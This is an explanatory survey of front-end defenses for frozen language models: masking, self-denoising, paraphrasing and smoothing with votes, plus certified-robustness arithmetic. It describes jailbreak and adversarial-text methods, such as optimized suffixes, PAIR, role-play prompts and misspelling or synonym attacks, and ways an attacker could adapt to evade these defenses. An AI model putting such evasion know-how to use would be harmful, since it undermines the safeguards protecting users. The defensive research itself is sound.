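# Self-Denoising and Paraphrasing Front Ends for Frozen Language Models

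## What a front end does and what it has to achieve

A front end is a processing step that alters a text before it reaches a language model. It defends against text that an attacker has worded or spelled to make the model err, and it works by changing the text again in the hope of undoing the attacker's changes. The model stays frozen, meaning that the defender does not change its weights and often cannot see them. Some front ends hide random words and have a model fill them in. Others reword the whole text, split its words into unusual pieces, or send several altered copies to the model and take the majority answer.

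The better-known way to harden a neural network is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the network to answer correctly despite them. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is difficult for large language models because their size means further training takes a lot of compute, and because companies don't release the parameters of many of them. Generating the attacks also takes a lot of compute. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports that crafting one attack string against a chat model can take hours on several graphics processors, whereas strong adversarial training for images needs fewer than ten gradient steps per training step. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues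 instead used a substitute that takes less compute, mixing harmful prompts written by people into the fine-tuning of a model with seven billion parameters. Machine-made attacks then succeeded on 95 to 96% of harmful requests, compared with 96% without the mixing. This is weak evidence about well-aligned models, because the model also complied with about nine in ten of the same requests when nobody attacked it.

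Someone who can use a model only through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns answers, cannot retrain it but can add a front end. A provider may also prefer a front end to maintaining and validating a second, more robust version of its model. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) had already made this case for image classifiers.

### Two kinds of target

A text classifier sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Suppose it labels "A slow start, but the second half is wonderful" as positive, and an attacker then changes the last word to "wondreful". If the label flips to negative, this word-level attack has worked, because any human reader still sees the same opinion. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) shows a real case in which ChatGPT reversed its judgment of a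 tweet's sentiment after minor edits. In the paper's tests, the attacker could change at most 10% of the words. This limit makes the problem well defined, because we know the right answer and can count the changes.

Chat models are a different sort of target because their developers have trained them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. One type appends an optimized suffix to the request. A search program assembles this suffix from word fragments, punctuation and code to find a string that stops the model from refusing, and the result looks like gibberish to a reader. The suffixes that Jain and colleagues studied were 20 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the search used 513,000 model evaluations across two models. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that such suffixes are brittle, and that changing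 10% of the characters could push a suffix's success rate below 1%.

A semantic jailbreak contains no odd string. It might set up a story in which a character with expert knowledge and no rules answers the forbidden question, or present the request as a hypothetical case. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) calls a prompt semantic only if it reads as ordinary fluent language and has no short stretch of text whose removal would disarm it. The line between the types is not settled. *Breaking the Assumptions* classifies PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, as token-level, while *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as prompt-level. Many defenses are tested against PAIR, so its label affects how well they seem to work against fluent prompts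 in general.

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the 10% limit. Jain and colleagues observe that no human checks the prompt, so the attacker gains little by keeping the changes small and can fill the model's input window. They propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead. A guarantee based on the number of changed words therefore needs further argument before it can be extended from film reviews to jailbreaks.

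### The common form

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, wrote many image defenses of this family as f(g(x)), where x is the input, f the existing classifier and g a preprocessor whose output stays close to x. For text it helps to break g into parts. A random change M damages the input, a repair step D restores readable text, the frozen model f answers, and the procedure repeats over several copies before a vote. In the notation of Ji and colleagues, the defended classifier returns

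$$g'(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P_{s}\big(f(D(M(x,s))) = c\big)$$

Here s is a random choice of positions to hide, and c ranges over the possible classes. The formula gives the class that f returns most often across all such choices. A text of normal length has too many choices to try them all, so in practice the defender draws N copies and counts how often f returns each class.

In the film review, M might hide three of the nine words and leave "A slow ____, but the ____ half is ____". D fills the gaps, and f classifies the completed sentence. If D fills the last gap with "excellent", it removes the misspelling and preserves the opinion. But D could also guess "dull", which would change the opinion. Because a single guess can be wrong, the vote combines the results from several copies with different words hidden.

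Few methods use every part. The main ones differ as follows.

| Front end | Random change M | Repair D | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | hides words | none | yes |
| Self-denoising | hides words | the frozen model fills the gaps | yes |
| Paraphrasing | none | a language model rewords the prompt | no |
| Retokenization | splits words into unusual tokens | none | no |
| SmoothLLM | alters characters | none | yes |
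| Semantic smoothing | picks a type of rewriting | the rewriting itself | yes |
| Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing | alters characters or words | rewriting | yes |

Chat models need one more component, because a majority vote can't be taken directly over seven free-text replies. Robey and colleagues use a judge, a function that marks each reply as a jailbreak or not. Their system finds the majority mark and returns one of the replies that received it. The extra model calls add computing time. Self-denoising with seven copies takes seven calls to fill gaps and seven to answer, while the bare model takes one.

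Any front end must destroy what the attacker added to a prompt while keeping what the user meant. Doing only one of these is easy. Robey and colleagues note that changing every character of a prompt would stop any attack, but the model would then receive nonsense from every user. Passing the prompt through unchanged preserves both the meaning and the attack. A front end is therefore useful only if some transformation destroys the attack and leaves the meaning intact.

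There is good reason to expect front ends to disrupt word-level attacks more than they disrupt the meaning of the input. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies random masking to search ranking, argues that if the attacker has altered few words and the defender hides many, the altered words will seldom all remain visible, and those that do are usually too few to mislead the model. The meaning of a review tends to be spread over several words, so it is more likely to survive. An optimized suffix is similarly vulnerable because it depends on exact characters, while the request before it does not.

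In repairing the prompt, D may also restore the attack that M disrupted. Lin and colleagues consider this objection to their own method and argue that the steps do not cancel out, because disruption changes a few words locally while rewording draws on the meaning of the whole prompt. That is plausible for a gibberish suffix, which has little meaning to recover. It is much less plausible for a semantic jailbreak, because the attack is part of the prompt's meaning and a step that faithfully preserves the meaning also preserves the attack. Pratap and colleagues point out, for example, that the most natural way to fill the gaps in a role-play prompt is to restore the role-play.

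### What a vote can and cannot do

Voting looks like a remedy for unreliable transformations, and under one condition it is. Take N = 7 independent copies of one attack prompt, and let p be the probability that the attack survives in any one of them. The majority fails if at least four copies fail, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{t=4}^{7} \binom{7}{t} p^{t}(1-p)^{7-t}$$

A majority vote helps only when p, the probability that a single copy fails, is below 0.50. At exactly 0.50 it makes no difference. If p is 0.30, the majority fails with probability 0.126, so the vote cuts the risk by more than half. If p is 0.70, the majority fails with probability 0.874, and the defender would do better with a single copy.

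Robey and colleagues use the same binomial sum to calculate how often their defense succeeds. Lin and colleagues turn it into a requirement. To hold with probability at least 1 − ε, they show, it is enough for each copy to hold with probability

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

For seven copies and a target of 95%, this bound requires each copy to hold with probability of at least 0.963. With 100 copies the requirement falls to 0.622, which is why more copies help a transformation that is only moderately reliable. The requirement never falls below one half, however many copies are used. Lin and colleagues describe the bound as tight, but for small votes it is much stricter than necessary. The exact sum for seven copies already reaches 95% when each copy holds with probability of about 0.775.

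The arithmetic also applies to one prompt at a time, so an average over many prompts can mislead. If half the attacks in a test set never survive the transformation and the other half survive in 60% of copies, the average failure rate of a single copy is 0.30, as in the favorable example above. But a vote over seven copies raises the rate for the second half from 0.60 to 0.71 and leaves the first half at zero, so the overall rate rises from 0.30 to about 0.355. To predict whether voting will help, a defender has to look at how failures cluster by prompt.

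### Who attacks, and what the attacker knows

The value of p depends on how the attacker prepared the prompt. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the prompt against the undefended model, then uses it on the defended one. Ji and colleagues collected prompts that had jailbroken Vicuna, an open chat model, and sent them to Vicuna behind each defense. Every prompt in such a set has already jailbroken the bare model, so the bare model's defense score is zero by construction. The prompts are also fitted to how the bare model processes their exact text, so almost any change to that text may make them fail. In an adaptive attack, the attacker works against the whole system, including the front end, and keeps the prompts that succeed.

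*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defense must survive non-adaptive attacks, but that doing so shows very little about its strength. Athalye and colleagues had found, for example, that seven of nine image defenses from one machine learning conference worked mainly by depriving the attacker's search of useful feedback. Attacks that accounted for this defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Researchers did run adaptive tests on later defenses, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past thirteen of them in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

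Jain and colleagues doubted that this history would simply repeat itself with text. Images vary continuously, so a search can adjust them by tiny amounts in whatever direction helps. Text changes in whole tokens, and the search programs of 2023 performed poorly when they had to satisfy a second goal besides the jailbreak. A defense that multiplies the computation an attacker needs might therefore be worth having even if it can be broken in principle. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that better search programs could remove this advantage. Their argument also covers only machine-optimized strings, not jailbreaks that a person writes without a search program, such as a persuasive story.

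Failing a non-adaptive test demonstrates a weakness in a front end, but a front end that passes might still fail against an attacker who studies it. Pratap and colleagues ran this kind of test, using publicly circulating prompts that were not tuned to any defense.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and every detail of the defense. In the gray-box setting, which Jain and colleagues consider more realistic for commercial services, the attacker lacks key parts, such as the weights of the chat model or of the paraphraser in front of it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. An attack can be adaptive even with black-box access. PAIR, for example, requires only the system's replies, so an attacker can run it against a defended system as easily as an undefended one.

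Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. They allow a secret only if the defender can replace it easily and the attacker cannot extract it by querying. Random masks drawn afresh for each query meet both conditions. It is less clear whether the choice of paraphraser does, since changing it may mean finding and testing another model.

### How to score a defense

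The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that obtain the harmful answer. The defense success rate (DSR), as Ji and colleagues define it, is the share of harmful prompts that the model recognizes as harmful and refuses. The two need not add up to 100%. If 100 jailbreak prompts produce 20 harmful answers, 65 refusals and 15 replies saying the model cannot understand the request, the ASR is 20% and the DSR is 65%. This distinction matters especially for front ends, because heavy damage to a prompt can confuse the model as well as prevent harmful answers. Lin and colleagues classify every reply as acceptance or refusal, so a DSR under their scheme is not directly comparable with one under Ji and colleagues' definition. Both rates also depend on the judge, which may be a list of tell-tale phrases or another language model.

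Either rate also needs a baseline, because even a perfect front end would only strip the attack and pass the bare harmful request to the frozen model. If the model tends to answer such requests, removing the attack does not make it refuse.

The effect on ordinary users is harder to judge from the published results. For a classifier, the natural measure is clean accuracy, the share of unattacked texts it still classifies correctly. A chat model can give worse answers or over-refuse, which means turning down harmless requests. Lin and colleagues see a trade-off among existing defenses, with character-level changes tending to cause wrongful refusals and paraphrasing tending to let more attacks through. They measure helpfulness by counting how many of 541 benchmark instructions the model follows. This score does not distinguish wrongful refusals from failures caused by a clumsy rewording that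 drops part of the instruction. Pratap and colleagues do not measure over-refusal for the single-prompt defenses. Without such a measurement, a low ASR could come from a system that refuses too much.

### From image denoisers to self-denoising

The combination of noise, repair and voting comes from image classification. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most frequent answer, which yields a provable guarantee if the classifier handles noise well. Ordinary classifiers don't, so Salman and colleagues put a separate denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. They trained it to remove only the noise added by the defender, not the attacker's. On ImageNet photographs, for attacks up to a fixed size, this raised the share of images with a provably correct answer from 4% to 31% without access to the classifier's internals; a classifier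 retrained on noisy images reached 52%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) recounts that researchers in 2022 used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step, as the denoiser. For text, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hid words instead of adding noise. Their method, RanMASK, did not require the defender to know how attackers choose their synonyms, but it relied on fine-tuning the classifier to read texts with gaps, which is impossible with a frozen model. Because a large language model can follow many kinds of instruction, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prompted the frozen model itself to fill in the gaps and then classify the result, so they had no second network to train.

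## Filling in masked words before classifying

Zhang and colleagues introduced a method called SelfDenoise for classifiers in 2023. In 2024, Ji and colleagues, largely the same team, reprinted the classification results and added tests on chat models.

### One review, step by step

Take a longer version of the earlier film review: "The plot takes a while to get going, but the second half is wonderful and the ending is very moving." It has 20 words. An attacker who may change 10% of them writes "wondreful" and "mvoing", and suppose the undefended model then labels the review negative. With a mask rate of 5%, SelfDenoise would process the attacked review like this:

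1. A program picks one of the 20 positions at random and puts a placeholder there. Suppose it hides "half".
2. The program sends the sentence to the frozen model and asks it to replace each placeholder with a suitable word, returning a natural and coherent sentence of the same length. Two solved examples show the model what to do. The model writes out the whole sentence, including the words that were never hidden.
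3. In a separate call, the same model reads the completed sentence and labels it positive or negative.
4. The program goes back to the attacked review, hides a different random word, and repeats the two calls.
5. After a set number of copies, the most frequent label becomes the answer.

For news articles, the instruction specifies exactly one word per placeholder and includes no solved examples. The printed pseudocode in Ji and colleagues omits the filling step and passes the masked text straight to the classifier, so reimplementations should follow their formula instead.

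Filling in masked words works only when enough of the text remains. If the program hid 16 of the 20 words and left "plot", "second", "is" and "very", the model could write almost any sentence around them, and its sentiment might not match the original. Above a 60% mask rate, SelfDenoise therefore deletes the placeholders and has the model classify the remaining words. Ji and colleagues tested mask rates in steps of ten percentage points, so in practice deletion applied from 70% upward. The model does no denoising at those rates, which will matter for the certified results.

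### The attacks and the competing defenses

Both attacks in the experiment look for the words that matter most to the classifier and then damage them. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which is designed for an attacker who can see a classifier's scores but not its internals. The program estimates how much each word contributes to the score and misspells the highest-ranked ones by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting a letter, so "artist" might become "artsit". Many classifiers at the time looked up whole words in a fixed dictionary and treated misspelled words as unknown. Large language models receive "artsit" as an unusual sequence of word pieces, or tokens, and may still recognize it.

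*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) has a wider choice of edits. It can insert a space into a word, delete a letter, swap two letters, replace a letter with a look-alike character, such as an "o" with a zero, or replace the word with one close to it in meaning. It tries all five and keeps the edit that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer. These edits rarely change what a human understands. When online workers labeled a sample of the texts, they gave 94.9% of the attacked ones their original label, compared with 95.5% of the untouched ones.

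Zhang and colleagues compared SelfDenoise with two other defenses that vote over randomly altered copies of a text. RanMASK hides words and leaves the gaps open, while *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces words with related ones. Both normally involve training, and Ye and colleagues trained their classifier on texts with random replacements. In the SelfDenoise experiment, every method ran on the same model without fine-tuning. This is the right comparison for someone who has only a frozen model, but it shows little about how SelfDenoise would compare with RanMASK or SAFER when they include their usual training.

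### What the experiment found

The frozen model was Alpaca, an instruction-following version of the Llama language model released in 2023. It classified texts from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and AG News, a collection of short news items about sports, world affairs, technology or business. The attacks ran against the complete system, including the front end and the vote, and could change at most 10% of the words in a text. Robust accuracy is the share of texts that the system still classified correctly after the attack. All figures are percentages.

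| Texts | Defense | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, DeepWordBug | Robust accuracy, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 89.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| SST-2 | SAFER | 85.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 |
| SST-2 | RanMASK | 84.0 | 52.5 | 48.0 |
| SST-2 | SelfDenoise | 90.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| AG News | None | 85.0 | 58.5 | 50.5 |
| AG News | SAFER | 83.0 | 55.5 | 53.0 |
| AG News | RanMASK | 82.0 | 58.0 | 53.0 |
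| AG News | SelfDenoise | 84.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 |

SelfDenoise had the highest robust accuracy in all four comparisons, and its clean accuracy stayed within one point of the undefended model's. RanMASK lost five points of clean accuracy on the film reviews and three on the news. Filling in the masked words seems to recover most of the accuracy that masking loses on clean texts.

The attacks still succeeded often. On film reviews, DeepWordBug lowered SelfDenoise's accuracy from 90.0% to 64.5%, which means it caused errors on more than a quarter of the reviews that the system had classified correctly. Without a defense, the same attack lowered Alpaca's accuracy by 37 points. SelfDenoise therefore prevented about a third of the loss on film reviews and, by the same calculation, a little under half of the loss on news.

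Ji and colleagues report gains under DeepWordBug of 13.2% on SST-2 and 19.7% on AG News over the second-best method. These gains are relative. In percentage points, the lead is 7.5 on SST-2 (57.0 to 64.5) and 11.5 on AG News (58.5 to 70.0). The second-best method on AG News was plain Alpaca with no defense, which did slightly better than both SAFER and RanMASK.

Each robust accuracy comes from only 200 texts, which leaves a good deal of room for chance. For a share p measured on n texts, the usual 95% margin is

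$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With n = 200, this gives a margin of between 6 and 7 points either way for every robust accuracy in the table. The margin on a difference between two independent figures is larger, about 9.5 points, so the leads of 11.5 and 13 points on AG News are probably real, but the 7.5-point lead over SAFER on SST-2 could be due to chance. The 1.5-point lead under TextBugger is three reviews out of 200. SelfDenoise beats the undefended model by more than the margin in all four cases, though narrowly on SST-2 under TextBugger, where the gap is 10.5 points.

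This calculation may be too strict if all the defenses were tested on the same 200 texts, since some texts are easy or hard for every method. A paired comparison would count only the texts on which two methods disagree. The 7.5-point lead over SAFER is a net gain of 15 texts, which would be statistically significant by the usual test if the two methods disagreed on fewer than about 59 texts. The published figures don't include the number of disagreements. They also come from a single run, so they don't show how much the results would change with different random masks.

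### Where the gain comes from

*RobustMask* argues for masking on the assumption that the defender hides many words, but the experiment above hid very few. Ji and colleagues used a mask rate of 5% for every method because smaller rates had given better robust accuracy on their validation texts. At that rate, most of the copies in the vote still contain the complete attack. In the 20-word review, one word is hidden, and both misspellings stay visible in 90% of the copies. In a 40-word news item, two words are hidden and up to four are altered. When four are altered, all of them stay visible in 81% of the copies.

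RanMASK's results agree with this arithmetic. It hides words at the same rate as SelfDenoise and also takes a vote, but it changed robust accuracy by +0.5 and −0.5 points under DeepWordBug and by +3.0 and +2.5 under TextBugger, all well within the margin of error. Whatever produced SelfDenoise's larger gains must have been introduced with the filling step.

The model may well correct misspellings in unmasked words while it fills the gap, such as changing "wondreful" to "wonderful", because it has to write out the whole review and is told to produce a natural and coherent sentence. The instructions for film reviews and news do not forbid this, but Ji and colleagues later instructed chat models to leave all unmasked words unchanged.

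Earlier work shows that correcting spelling can weaken these attacks. Li, Ji and colleagues passed attacked comments through a commercial spell checker before sending them to Perspective, Google's service for detecting toxic comments. DeepWordBug's success rate fell from 33.5% to 16.5%, and TextBugger's from 60.1% to 35.6%. The spell checker fixed fewer than 10% of the cases in which TextBugger had replaced a word with one of similar meaning, because these replacements are spelled correctly. A language model that considers the whole sentence might do better, but a correctly spelled word would give it less evidence of an attack than a misspelled one.

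Randomness could also interfere with the attacker's search. DeepWordBug ranks words by small changes in the classifier's score. When the defense draws new masks for every query, part of each change is noise, and the attacker may use its few permitted edits on words that hardly matter. An earlier method of the same kind offers some support. In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Song and Qiu (2022) masked random words in several copies of a text, filled the gaps with BERT, a smaller language model trained for that purpose, and averaged the classifier's scores. They found that adding more copies stopped helping beyond a certain point. They suspected that averaging over more copies smooths the score, which lets the attacker see small differences between candidate words.

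Their other results show that randomness can also help the attacker. On 100 film reviews attacked with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, the undefended classifier was 10% accurate. Accuracy was 20% with one masked and refilled copy and 72% with several. A likely reason is that a system using a single random copy gives a slightly different answer each time, so an attacker who tries many edits needs only one chance error to record a success. Averaging over several copies makes such errors rare.

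Spelling repair seems the more likely of the two explanations for most of SelfDenoise's gain, although this is an inference. RanMASK draws its masks just as randomly and gained almost nothing, so random masks alone did not protect Alpaca. The filling step adds some randomness of its own, however, because the model may reword a sentence differently when different words are masked. If repair were the whole explanation, SelfDenoise should also help more against DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, than against TextBugger, which can use synonyms. Its gains over the undefended model were 12.5 and 10.5 points respectively on the film reviews, but 11.5 and 15.5 on the news. The margins of error are nearly ten points, so these differences are too small to settle the question.

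Ji and colleagues did not run an experiment that separates the two causes, though it would be simple to do. One could ask the model to rewrite the attacked text with no words hidden, or count how many of the attacker's misspellings remain after the filling step. One could also save the attacked texts that defeated plain Alpaca and run them through SelfDenoise, so that the attacker's search plays no part in the result.

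### Rewriting without masks

Later work left out the masks but corrected a different part of the input. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) attacked the instruction that tells a model what to do, such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text", and did not alter the texts. They then told the model that the instruction might have been altered, gave it three solved examples, and asked it to restore the original. In the iterative version, the model receives its own correction and tries again until the wording stops changing or it has made five attempts.

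They tested two open models, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and Flan-T5 Large, on three tasks: judging grammar, deciding whether a passage answers a question, and classifying the sentiment of SST-2 reviews. Each task had six differently worded instructions. The measure was the performance drop rate, which compares accuracy under the altered instruction with accuracy under the clean one:

$$\text{drop rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the altered instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the clean instruction}}$$

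A drop rate of 0.10 means that the model lost a tenth of its correct answers. The main results, averaged over models and tasks, were these:

| Method | Drop rate, DeepWordBug | Drop rate, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.077 | 0.174 |
| One round of self-denoising | 0.016 | 0.130 |
| Iterative self-denoising | 0.015 | 0.125 |
| Vote over five rewritten instructions | 0.037 | 0.130 |
| Self-denoising with fine-tuning, iterative | 0.030 | 0.072 |

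Iterative self-denoising by the frozen model removed about 80% of the loss from misspellings but only 28% of the loss from synonyms. This fits the idea that rewriting mainly repairs spelling, and it shows that rewriting can do so without masks. Most of the benefit came in the first round. Voting over five rewrites did no better than a single rewrite against synonyms, and did worse against misspellings. Fine-tuning the model on about 2,900 pairs of altered and original texts helped considerably with synonyms, but a defender with a frozen model cannot do this.

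When nobody had altered the instruction, rewriting it barely changed average accuracy, which was 80.0% compared with 80.1% for the plain model. It also takes little computation, because a service can repair its instruction once and use it for every text. SelfDenoise must rewrite each text in full for every copy in the vote, whereas the classification itself requires only a word or two of output. But the developer of a classification service usually writes the instruction, while outsiders supply the texts, so the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues is more relevant to carelessly written instructions than to an attacker who submits a doctored review.

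It also suggests that newer models are not necessarily more robust to misspellings. The undefended Llama 3 had a drop rate of 0.192, more than three times the 0.059 of Flan-T5, which is older and smaller. Llama 3 is well behind the models of 2026, and a stronger model may be harder to fool and better at repair, which would leave the front end with less to add. It is therefore unclear whether the gains measured on Alpaca, a 2023 model, would carry over to newer ones.

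*Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each attacked text before passing it to a BERT classifier. The classifier was a separate, fine-tuned model, whereas SelfDenoise uses the same model to clean up the text and classify it. Under the stronger of two TextFooler settings, accuracy on AG News was 81.3%, compared with 19.4% for an undefended classifier in earlier tests by Li, Song and Qiu.

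This headline result depends on knowing the correct label, which no real defender does. The prompt gave GPT-3.5 both the wrong label and the correct one, with an instruction to write a sentence that the classifier would assign to the correct label. Accuracy was 78% when Moraffah and colleagues removed that instruction, and they concluded that the method does not depend on knowing the correct label. Their third prompt is a better guide to practice because it contained no label, only an instruction to paraphrase. With that prompt, accuracy fell to 52.7%.

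That is still a large improvement on 19.4%, and it was achieved against synonyms, which the spell checker could hardly correct. However, Moraffah and colleagues tested only transfer attacks. When Li, Song and Qiu let TextFooler search against their complete system, the system's accuracy on the same news collection was only 34.9%. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the two figures don't show which defense is better.

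Rewriting can also change a text's meaning without changing its label. One AG News item reported that consumer prices had fallen because a sharp rise in energy costs had reversed. After the attack and the rewriting, the item attributed the fall in prices to a significant increase in energy costs. The classifier still correctly filed it under business, so it counts as a success in the accuracy score. A system summarizing the item or answering questions about it would have repeated the error. Moraffah and colleagues also report accuracy on clean texts only for the classifier without the rewriting step, so their results do not show how much rewriting would reduce accuracy on ordinary users' texts.

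An attacker who knows that a front end repairs spelling can use fewer misspellings and more synonyms, as Li and colleagues suggested in 2018. TextBugger did not do this deliberately when it was run against SelfDenoise. At each step it chose the edit that lowered the score most, and in its inventors' tests on commercial services, synonyms were among the edits it chose least often. The attacks Ji and colleagues ran on SelfDenoise were adaptive in that they searched against the defended system, but they used the default settings of a standard toolkit and were not adjusted to this defense. Ji and colleagues also did not report an attack that repeats each query and averages the scores to cancel out the random masks.

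## What the masking certificate guarantees

A certificate guarantees that replacing up to a certain number of words in a given text won't change the system's answer, whatever the replacements are. That number is the text's certified radius. Unlike robust accuracy measured with DeepWordBug or TextBugger, the guarantee doesn't depend on how well an attack program searches for damaging edits. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test texts that the system classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

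### Why a hidden change cannot matter

The attacked version of the 20-word review has two misspellings, "wondreful" and "mvoing". Suppose a program picks 16 positions at random and hides the words there in both the clean and attacked versions. If both misspelled words are hidden, the two masked copies are identical, so every later step, including any attempt to fill in the gaps, treats them the same way. If the model samples its words at random, the two completions may differ, but any given completion has the same probability for both copies. The attack can therefore affect only the copies in which at least one altered word is visible.

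Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved this for images, hiding pixels instead of words. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they kept only 45 of the 784 pixels in each copy. Their system classified about 97% of the images correctly and certified more than half of them against any change to eight pixels. RanMASK applied the argument to text.

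Let p be the share of all possible masked copies of the clean text that the model labels correctly. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the text has a certificate if

$$p - \beta\Delta > \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{L-dL}{L-mL}}{\binom{L}{L-mL}}$$

L is the number of words in the text. The attacker may change a share d of them, or dL words, and the program hides a share m, leaving L − mL visible. The denominator counts all the ways to choose the visible words, and the numerator counts the choices that avoid every altered word. Δ is therefore the share of copies that show at least one altered position. Among the clean text's copies that show such a position, β is the share that the model labels correctly. The formula includes β because an attacker can only take away votes that were already correct.

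The product βΔ is the share of all copies that show an altered position and receive the correct label. Subtracting it from p leaves the share of copies that hide every altered position and receive the correct label. The attacker cannot change these votes, so the certificate holds if they make up a majority of all votes.

### How much the program must hide

If the attacker changes one word, Δ is the share of words left visible. With a mask rate of 80%, four of the 20 words are visible, so a given word is visible in 20% of copies. With β set to 1, the condition becomes p > 0.70. At a mask rate of 50%, p would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. No choice of β can change this, because only half of the copies hide the altered word, which is not a majority.

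For a 20-word text and β = 1, p must exceed these values:

| Mask rate | Visible words | One changed word | Two changed words | Three changed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 10 or more | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 60% | 8 | 0.900 | impossible | impossible |
| 70% | 6 | 0.800 | impossible | impossible |
| 80% | 4 | 0.700 | 0.868 | impossible |
| 90% | 2 | 0.600 | 0.695 | 0.784 |

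Hiding more words lowers the threshold but makes the task harder. To certify a review against two changes at a 90% mask rate, the model must get the sentiment right from two random words about 70% of the time. Some reviews contain enough words like "wonderful" and "moving" to make that possible, but a review whose sentiment depends on a single word will usually fail certification.

A classifier can also be certified while ignoring its input. One that always answers "positive" has p = 1 on every positive review, so each of those reviews is certified whenever Δ is below one half. If half the reviews are positive, its certified accuracy is 50% at every radius that the mask rate allows. Certified accuracy on a two-class task should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 50%, especially at high mask rates, where a model given two or three words may default to one answer.

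The guarantee also covers replacements that reverse the meaning. If an attacker changes "very good" to "not good", a careful reader should change the label, but a certified system is guaranteed to keep it. In the journal version of the RanMASK paper, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) exclude such replacements from their definition of an attack, but their proof does not use the exclusion. A classifier that understood every text perfectly would therefore fall short of 100% certified accuracy, because the sentiment of some reviews depends on one word.

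### The choice of β

Levine and Feizi's theorem amounts to setting β to 1, which assumes that the model labels every copy showing an altered position correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. This pessimistic assumption makes the result hold whichever positions the attacker changes.

RanMASK uses a smaller β, which makes certificates easier to obtain. Zeng and colleagues describe a program that estimates β by drawing random sets of positions for the attacker to change. For each set, it samples masked copies that show at least one of those positions and measures how often the classifier labels them correctly, then averages the results across sets. In tests with 200 sets, this average was almost identical to p, so Zeng and colleagues used p in place of β. The condition becomes p(1 − Δ) > 0.5. For a 20-word text with two changed words and a mask rate of 80%, this lowers the threshold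 for p from 0.868 to 0.792.

The near-perfect agreement comes from the averaging. Every masked copy has the same number of visible words, so a randomly drawn set of positions is equally likely to overlap with the visible words in any copy. Averaging over all the sets weights each copy equally and gives p for any classifier. The test therefore provides no information about an attacker who chooses positions deliberately.

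Such an attacker can defeat the estimate. Consider a 20-word review at a mask rate of 80% in which one word is decisive. The model correctly labels every copy that shows this word, which is 20% of the copies, and 56% of the rest, so p is 0.648. With p in place of β, the left side of the condition is 0.648 × 0.80, or 0.518, and the program issues a certificate against one changed word. But if the attacker replaces the decisive word with one that always misleads the model, only copies that hide it can still get the right label. The correctly labeled copies are then 44.8% of the total, so the vote returns the wrong label. With β = 1, the program would not have issued the certificate, because 0.648 is below the required 0.70.

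A sound estimate would use the worst positions for the defender. For one changed word, the program could count, for each word in the text, the copies that hide that word and receive the correct label. The smallest count would have to exceed half of all copies, with an allowance for sampling error. This would often be less strict than β = 1 and would still be a guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues refer to the RanMASK procedure for the details of the calculation, so their certified accuracies probably rest on the same estimate. *MaskPure* (2024), which also certifies texts by masking random words, explicitly adopts that estimate. These figures are better read as estimates of robustness to changes at random positions than as proven lower bounds.

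### From sampled votes to a guarantee

The value of p is an average over all possible masked copies, and there are usually too many to run. Hiding five words out of 20 can be done in 15,504 ways. (Zeng and colleagues give 1,860,480, which counts the same five positions once for every order in which they could be drawn.) Zhang and colleagues instead sampled 500 copies of each text and calculated a lower bound on p from the number of correct labels. RanMASK uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard method for proportions. If n_c of n copies receive the correct label, the bound is

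$$\underline{p} = B(\alpha;\; n_c,\; n-n_c+1)$$

where B is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with the two parameters that follow the semicolon. With α = 0.05, the true p lies above the bound with 95% confidence. If 450 of 500 copies are correct, the bound is about 0.875, and if all 500 are correct, it is 0.994. To certify a 20-word text against one change at a mask rate of 80%, with β = 1, the model must label at least 368 of the 500 copies correctly. Zhang and colleagues do not state which confidence level they used.

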